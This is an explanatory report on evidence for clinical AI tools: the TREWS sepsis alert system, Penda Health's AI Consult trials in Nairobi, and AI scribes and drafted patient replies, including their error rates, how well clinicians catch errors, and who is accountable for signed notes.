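Developers at Johns Hopkins University worked with nurses and intensive-care doctors from the start to build TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, clinicians' feedback led the developers to make TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. The system is also designed to account for other illnesses that can look like sepsis.

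Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 visits and stays and raised 31,591 alerts, about one for every 15. It caught 82% of sepsis cases. Staff assessed 53% of alerts within an hour and 73% within three, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they assessed. That is higher than Epic's 13–26%, but the figures are not directly comparable because the staff who judged whether a TREWS alert was right had just seen it.

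*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026), a review, summarises the best-known result, which comes from a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis at the five hospitals. When staff confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they did not (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), or about 19% lower in relative terms.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because nobody randomly assigned patients to a quick or slow response. Doctors probably respond fastest when the signs of sepsis are clear. Patients with a confusing mix of illnesses may wait longer and also be more likely to die, however quickly anyone responds. If, hypothetically, 10% of clear cases and 20% of unclear ones died regardless of response speed, patients who got a fast response would still die less often, because more of them would be clear cases.

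| | Clear cases | Unclear cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patients with a prompt response | 700 | 300 | 70 + 60 = 130 (13%) |
| 1,000 patients with a late response | 300 | 700 | 30 + 140 = 170 (17%) |

Prompt responses appear to save 40 lives per 1,000 patients, although they save none. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but hospital records only indirectly capture how puzzling a case looked. A well-staffed ward may also respond faster and give better care in general, which would make prompt responses look more effective than they are. The bias could instead make them look less effective if staff respond fastest to the patients closest to death.

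The comparison also can't show whether the alert itself saves lives, because every patient in it had an alert. Prompt treatment very plausibly saves lives, but the alert contributes only if staff would have acted more slowly without it. Testing this requires similar patients for whom the software shows no alert, ideally chosen at random.

*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning alerts in emergency care, and only three looked at what happened to patients. In one of these, a randomised trial in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with the alert, compared with about 60% with usual care. The trial is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but not that it saves lives.

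### How AI Consult checks a visit in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship. Penda's first AI tool, introduced in 2024, gave feedback when the officer clicked a button, and officers used it in only about 60% of visits. They also often ignored correct advice. In Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Penda and OpenAI describe the replacement, AI Consult, which runs without anyone asking for it:

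1. When the officer finishes part of the record, such as the notes, the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on, the record system sends the text so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o.
2. The model checks it against instructions that include Kenyan guidelines and examples of serious and minor errors. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
3. Green appears as a tick and means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer may open or leave. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.
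4. The officer decides what to do. If the officer changes the entry, the check runs again.

Penda had to adjust when the check ran and how readily it showed red. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions showed red whenever part of the patient's history was missing. Penda relaxed that rule because following it would have changed how officers worked too drastically, but kept red for missing vital signs such as temperature.

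### Fewer errors, but only after coaching

Between January and April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers in 15 clinics. The study reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used the AI.

For the first month, officers received training but no further encouragement. Penda then found that they often acknowledged red alerts without changing anything. It tracked the share of visits that ended with at least one red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. The software also ran unseen during visits by officers without AI Consult, so Penda could calculate the rate for them too.

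| | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Left in red, officers with AI Consult | 35–40% at the start | 20% |
| Left in red, officers without it | 35–40% at the start | 40% |
| Reduction in diagnostic errors with AI Consult | 6.4% (not significant) | 16.0% |
| Reduction in treatment errors with AI Consult | 4.3% (not significant) | 12.7% |

At first, officers who saw the red alerts left about as many problems unresolved as colleagues who never saw them. In response, Penda appointed an experienced user at each clinic to help the others. It also discussed cases in which an alert had improved care, and sent each officer their own rate of unresolved problems and how it compared with colleagues'. Many were surprised by their ranking. Coaches also taught officers to fill in the record during the visit, because some had been doing it after the patient left to collect medicines.

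Coaching may not explain all of the improvement. During the first month Penda also fixed a fault that had made the alerts slow, and continued to refine the thresholds. Not everyone improved, as the officers with the highest left-in-red rates slipped back towards the end.

Officers also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which AI Consult's first check of at least one part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers who used it and stayed at 45–50% among officers who didn't. This suggests that users' first attempts improved, though some of the drop may be due to better note-taking.

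The same doubt applies to the main result, because the panel's doctors could judge only what the officer had written, and officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes. Some of the errors they avoided may have been gaps in the notes rather than mistakes in care. Two doctors rating the same visit also agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. Many errors remained. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. Visits also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

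Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer.

Penda's safety reports include two deaths that its reviewers thought correct use of AI Consult might have prevented. One patient was a young adult with chest pain, whose officer had no access to the tool and could not see the red alerts it produced. The other was a baby with low oxygen. The baby's officer had access, but the death came early in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them. The reviewers found no case in which the AI's advice had caused harm.

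OpenAI, whose model the tool was built on, funded the study, selected the doctors who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis and writing. The raters did not know which group each visit came from, which reduces the risk of bias, but an independent test was clearly desirable.

### The randomised trial that followed

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The officers saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The trial received funding from the Gates Foundation. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

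The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return with the same symptoms, a need for emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% of those without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other.

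The trial did not establish whether the tool helps patients. The researchers had designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was optimistic for clinics where 98% of patients already did well. They estimate that the true effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

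The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, in largely the same clinics. Some officers in the comparison group may therefore have just spent weeks using AI Consult. If they had learned from it, as the earlier study suggests, the difference between the groups would shrink.

An average over common illnesses can also hide a large benefit to a few people. One Nairobi clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her identify a baby's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. A single case can't show how often this happens, and finding such a defect would barely change a 14-day failure rate.

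The evidence on the officers' decisions is more favourable. Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used AI Consult. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) leads with this result. But the result again comes from written records, and the trial found no improvement in specific measures such as correct antibiotic use for fever.

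The doctors also examined 1,000 red alerts. They rated 92% as safe and appropriate and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The doctors judged the officer's response unjustified in 72% of cases, which must include many where the officer partly followed the advice. Penda offered no extra incentives to use the tool during this trial, and underreliance was evidently still common.

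### What made staff respond

| | Epic | TREWS | AI Consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it warns | When a score, updated every 15 minutes, crosses the hospital's threshold | After a sign of organ dysfunction | When the officer finishes part of the record |
| How often the warning is right | 13–26% of flagged patients (version 2) | 38% of assessed alerts, in the staff's judgement | 92% of red alerts, in a panel's judgement |
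| What staff did | Acknowledged 13% at one hospital system in 2023 | Assessed 89% | Followed 77% at least in part |

The largest difference is how common the problem is. Sepsis affects a few patients in every hundred, while Korom and colleagues' raters found treatment errors in about half of all visits. An alert about something that common will usually be right even if the software is mediocre. The raters found an error in 68% of visits that ended with a red alert about treatment. Adopting Penda's colour-coding would not bring Epic's sepsis alerts close to that rate. A hospital could get closer by limiting alerts to patients already at higher risk, but it would then miss sepsis in everyone else.

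Timing involves a similar compromise. TREWS alerts doctors only after organ dysfunction appears, which makes its alerts more believable, but by then the patient is already seriously ill. Epic's model can warn earlier, when a doctor has fewer bedside signs to confirm the warning. AI Consult alerts officers while they are still considering a decision, which they can often correct in seconds.

Requiring staff to acknowledge an alert does not ensure that they act on it. Penda's officers had to acknowledge every red alert, and in the first month many clicked through and carried on, much as the San Antonio driver ended his Ford's warnings by glancing at the road. The left-in-red rate was useful because it measured whether the problem remained afterwards. A hospital that counts only acknowledged alerts would miss problems that staff left unresolved.

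Staff coached to act on alerts may also follow wrong ones, just as doctors followed chatbot advice containing planted errors. One Penda officer complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. An officer whose ranking depends on clearing red alerts has a reason to comply even when an alert is wrong. Penda would need to track how often officers rightly overrule an alert as well as how often they leave one unresolved.

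US hospitals could also learn more from the alerts they already have. Penda could compare officers with and without AI Consult because it ran the software silently for half of them. Wong and colleagues could not test both Epic versions silently, because their hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. But a hospital could randomly assign wards to a higher or lower alert threshold and compare how quickly patients with sepsis receive antibiotics. Every ward would still have alerts, and the hospital would find out whether fewer, more accurate ones lead staff to respond sooner.

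## AI-drafted clinical notes and patient messages

In the Nairobi clinics, the clinical officer wrote the record and the software checked it. An ambient scribe reverses these roles. The program listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which the clinician then corrects and signs. Similar software drafts doctors' replies to patients' online messages.

### From a conversation to a signed note

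In a review of the technology, O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, describe the usual steps:

1. A microphone records the consultation.
2. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript that shows who said what.
3. A language model picks out what is clinically relevant and arranges it as a note, sometimes using the patient's existing record as well. A 15-minute visit takes about a minute to process.
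4. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and approves it.
5. The note goes into the patient's record. Some products then delete the recording.

Errors can arise in the second step. One speech recognition system transcribed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day as an instruction to wear it for ten minutes. Such systems also often omit or mistranscribe "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be a patient's only answer to a question.

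The third step requires judgement about what to leave out. When several AI scribes processed the same consultation, only 35.8% of their statements were consistent. A scribe also can't record what nobody says aloud, such as a swelling the doctor feels but does not mention.

When a patient writes through the hospital's website or app, a language model drafts a reply. The doctor can send the draft as it is, edit it, or write a new reply instead.

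In the AMA's survey, 28% of US doctors used AI for visit notes or billing codes, though use can be much higher in hospital systems that promote the tools. In the University of Wisconsin's hospital system, AI scribes now draft 64.2% of the notes for which they are suitable, according to *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026). But in a study at five American institutions, described in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, only 32% of scribe users had the tools on in more than half of their visits.

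### How often the drafts are wrong

Error rates depend heavily on what researchers count. The best figures from ordinary use come from a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, described by Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. Doctors rated 356 drafts of their own notes for three main kinds of error:

- An omission is information that the doctor would have included when writing without AI. Omissions occurred in 18% of drafts.
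- A hallucination is false information that nobody discussed. Hallucinations occurred in 11.5%.
- An accidental inclusion is something from the conversation that the draft got wrong or attributed to the wrong person, such as a spouse's anxiety medicine listed as the patient's. These occurred in 9.3%.

Most of the errors were minor, but 5.3% of the drafts contained one that the doctor thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would get about one such draft a day. The true rate of omissions may be higher, because the doctors typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit and could not report what they had forgotten.

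Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026. They used a language model to look for errors in the 565 resulting notes, then had that model and one from another company try to refute each important one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. These are some of them:

| Kind of error | In the consultation | In the draft |
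|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, four times a day | 500 mg up to four times a day |
| Wrong drug | Cetraben, a skin cream | Cetirizine, an antihistamine |
| Wrong person | Cancer in the patient's grandmother | Cancer in the patient's mother |
| Invented finding | A telephone call in which the doctor says they cannot examine the patient | A physical examination that describes a rash |
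| Plan recorded as done | A heart trace still to be arranged | A heart trace performed that day |
| Omission | "Your symptoms are suggestive of something called gastroenteritis" | Advice for gastroenteritis, but no diagnosis |

The scribes had no access to a patient record, so they sometimes invented names and dates that a hospital's system would have supplied. Without those errors, the rate falls to 24.8%. Two doctors separately reviewed small samples and confirmed 32 of the 33 errors they saw.

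They were also shown 13 of the rejected errors and judged all of them to be real, so the strict reviewing instructions had led the model to reject real errors. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model a lenient instruction, it accepted 79% of the candidate errors instead of 9.3%. Between 28% and 97% of the notes in their sample contained an error, depending on the standard. A hospital comparing two products therefore needs both tested in the same way, and an error rate in a brochure is nearly useless without the method used to measure it.

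Error rates look much lower when counted per sentence. In the largest such count, which Fox and colleagues describe as vendor-affiliated, 50 doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions of 3.45% of transcript sentences. If errors fell at random, a hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence would mean that about 36% of 30-sentence notes contained at least one. Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, so the real share would be lower.

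Doctors' own notes also contain errors. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison in which raters found hallucinations in 31% of AI-drafted notes and 20% of doctors' notes on the same visits. O'Kane and colleagues report that AI is less likely than clinicians to omit information but more likely to invent it or add irrelevant detail.

### Why a fluent draft is hard to check

Some errors are easy to catch because they make no sense. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that an AI scribe in a Dutch-speaking cardiology clinic turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", or plant care. Other errors are harder to catch. The same scribe once wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had described their cancer history. The cardiologist had given no such advice, but the sentence is normal in a medical note, so only someone who remembers the conversation would know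 it was wrong.

Older evidence about correcting dictation is therefore too optimistic a guide to how well human review corrects AI-drafted notes. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But dictation software mostly gets words wrong, while an ambient scribe also interprets the conversation, and its errors read as smoothly as the rest of the note.

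Omissions are even harder to catch than false statements. A doctor can check a false statement against their memory of the visit, but nothing on the page prompts them to look for missing information. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that the clinician has to notice the gap and then reconstruct the details from memory, which is part of the work the scribe was supposed to save. After a morning of similar consultations, a doctor may not remember which patient mentioned losing weight.

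Clinicians also have little reason to be suspicious when most drafts are good. Parasuraman and colleagues demonstrated this problem with flight simulations. In the Davis pilot, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Those untouched notes may have been correct, but the pilot did not compare the signed versions with what patients and doctors had said, so nobody knows how many errors remained in the signed notes. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training young doctors to use scribes, points out that deployment studies generally measure time and workload but not whether clinicians catch errors.

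### Planted errors in patient messages

In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to invented patients, and four of the drafts contained a serious error. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

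PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* tested whether 20 doctors would catch the errors in four faulty AI drafts. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. At least 13 doctors missed each error. Yet 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use.

Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without changing a word, and at least four others edited it but left the error in. A hospital that counts edits to judge whether its doctors check drafts carefully would have classed those who made edits as careful.

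The simulation had no group of doctors writing their own replies, so it can't show how many would have missed the child's diabetes without a draft. It also doesn't show that omissions are harder to spot, because doctors missed the misspelled drug name about as often as the other errors. But doctors missed errors often enough to matter even if real drafts are wrong much less often than four times in 18.

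The time savings are small. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a New York University study in which using a draft saved about 20 seconds per reply. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations at a rural health system. The researchers concluded that correcting a draft may take longer than writing the reply from scratch. These findings can both be true because the time saved depends on how much correction a draft needs. The danger is that sending a poor draft unchanged is faster than correcting it.

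### How an error spreads

An error in a signed note can affect a patient long after the visit. In *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, Stanciuc (2026) reports a warning from Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, that such errors may stay in the record unless the patient notices them. One patient was told they had demyelination, a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The test result had said "null demyelination", but the scribe had dropped "null". Another scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

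Later readers have even less chance of noticing, because they were not in the room. In one of Fox and colleagues' consultations, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, and the draft recorded an allergy to aspirin. If a doctor signed that note, the error could spread in several ways:

- An emergency doctor might withhold aspirin during a heart attack.
- Prescribing software might warn against aspirin each time someone ordered it.
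- A program that summarises records might repeat the allergy at the top of the page.
- At the next visit, a scribe that reads the existing record might copy the allergy into a new note.

After a few visits, the allergy would appear in several notes and look well established, though all would come from one inaudible answer. Software that checks a doctor's plan against the written record, as AI Consult does in Nairobi, would make this worse because it might flag a correct aspirin prescription as a mistake.

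### What randomised trials found

Scribes improve doctors' wellbeing more than they save them time. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial in which Paul Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), to one of two scribes or to their usual way of writing notes. The scribe Nabla cut the time spent on each note by 9.5% compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Microsoft's DAX Copilot cut it by 1.7%, which could easily be chance. Burnout scores improved by about 7% with either scribe.

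In the Wisconsin trial, 66 clinicians received an AI scribe made by Abridge in three randomly assigned waves. They spent about 20 minutes less a day on notes, and the share with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Consultant360 reports that their sense of professional fulfilment did not rise significantly. The clinicians had volunteered to use a scribe and knew when they had one, so some of the drop in exhaustion may come from getting a tool they wanted.

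The five-institution study found a smaller effect, 16 minutes less documentation a day, and no significant change in work outside normal hours. It was not randomised, but it compared more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 colleagues. Rebecca Mishuris, its senior author, said that these modest savings probably don't fully explain the fall in burnout seen in other research. Burnout probably also fell because doctors no longer have to type while the patient is talking. Patients interviewed in Wisconsin described their clinicians as more attentive, which seems a substantial benefit in itself.

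Evidence on the quality of the notes is mixed. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 30 raters compared notes by 11 AI scribes with notes by 18 clinicians, all based on recordings of five standard visits. The clinicians' notes scored higher in every case. But the clinicians were writing for a study and probably took more care than they would at the end of a busy day. The raters also scored the scribes' drafts without human correction, though a corrected draft would enter the record.

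The Wisconsin notes scored 4.57 out of 5 for thoroughness, which covers major omissions, but a language model appears to have given the scores. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested models in that role and found that nearly all did little better than chance at detecting what a note left out. The score is therefore weak evidence that the notes were complete.

### Minutes saved and minutes needed

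UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that average time per note fell by 41 seconds in the Nabla group and 18 seconds in the control group, so the scribe saved about 23 seconds per note. This allows a rough comparison with the time a full check would take.

That average includes many visits in which the doctor didn't use the scribe. Doctors used Nabla in 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, it was about 78 seconds per visit (23/0.295). The last row of the table assumes a 15-minute consultation at 140 words a minute and a doctor who reads 240 words a minute.

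| | Time per note |
|---|---|
| Expected without the scribe | 4 min 12 s |
| With the scribe, including whatever checking the doctor did | 2 min 54 s |
| Saved | 1 min 18 s |
| Reading the whole transcript | 8 min 45 s |

A doctor who read every transcript would lose far more time than the scribe saved. A check that took just 78 seconds longer than the one doctors already did would erase the saving. O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in simulations took 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft, longer than the UCLA doctors would have needed to write the note themselves. The comparison is loose because the settings differ, but it suggests that scribes save time partly because doctors check lightly.

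Reading one transcript in ten would take about 53 seconds per note on average, leaving 25 seconds of the time saved. The doctor would learn what kinds of error the scribe tends to make, but the check would not protect the other nine patients.

### Safeguards

Some AI scribes link each sentence of the draft to the part of the recording it came from, so the doctor can check a doubtful statement in seconds. This should help doctors catch invented findings and wrong doses, but no published trial seems to have measured whether it does, or how often busy doctors click the links. The links cannot help much with omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. For omissions, it might be more useful to mark the medical statements in the transcript that the draft did not use.

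Automated checkers can also miss omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which a checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries. But the models tested in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* were poor at finding what was missing. A hospital that relied on such a checker would remove many false statements but might wrongly conclude that its notes were complete.

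Better drafts would also reduce the work of checking. The Dartmouth team adapted its model to write more like the doctors there, which cut the editing needed by 26%, according to Patient Care Online (2026).

The most informative safeguard would be to compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings, because that measures the errors doctors miss. This requires keeping some recordings, though privacy is a good reason to delete them quickly. Asking patients for permission to keep a small random sample for a few weeks would be a reasonable compromise.

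### Who answers for a signed note

Health authorities largely agree that clinicians are responsible for the accuracy of AI-drafted notes. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analysed 74 official documents, 13 of which deal directly with AI scribes. Australia's safety commission leaves the clinician responsible for the quality and accuracy of a scribe's summary. The Medical Council of New Zealand says that AI is "not a substitute" for clinical judgement, and Manitoba's medical regulator requires doctors to "verify and validate" AI-generated text before it enters the record.

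Some authorities also place duties on organisations. NHS England expects a hospital or practice to appoint a clinical safety officer and document the risks, and it warns about automation bias. Ontario's privacy commissioner goes further and wants the software to mark text that nobody has reviewed and to block its disclosure until someone has. This is useful because it does not depend on the doctor's memory, but it cannot establish that the review was a good one.

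Atiku calls the shared approach a "drafting fiction". The text counts as a draft until the clinician approves it, and from then on the clinician is responsible for errors the software introduced. The guidance gives much less direction on when and how thoroughly the clinician should review the text. Testers in south-west England also found that the accuracy of AI scribes changed as suppliers updated them, so a doctor who has learned one version's weaknesses may not know the next one's.

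Stanciuc reports that England's health service uses 27 AI scribes, none of which the medicines and devices regulator has classified as a medical device. Their makers can therefore supply them to hospitals without first passing the safety tests that apply to medical devices.

Making the doctor responsible for the note is sensible, since the doctor is the only professional who heard the conversation. But this gives doctors a reason to check it without giving them the time, and hospitals may want to use the minutes saved for extra appointments. Wisconsin's hospital system has cut its costs by $4.4 million as most of its clinicians who used remote human scribes stopped using them. Hospitals could instead use a small part of such savings to pay people to compare signed notes with recordings.
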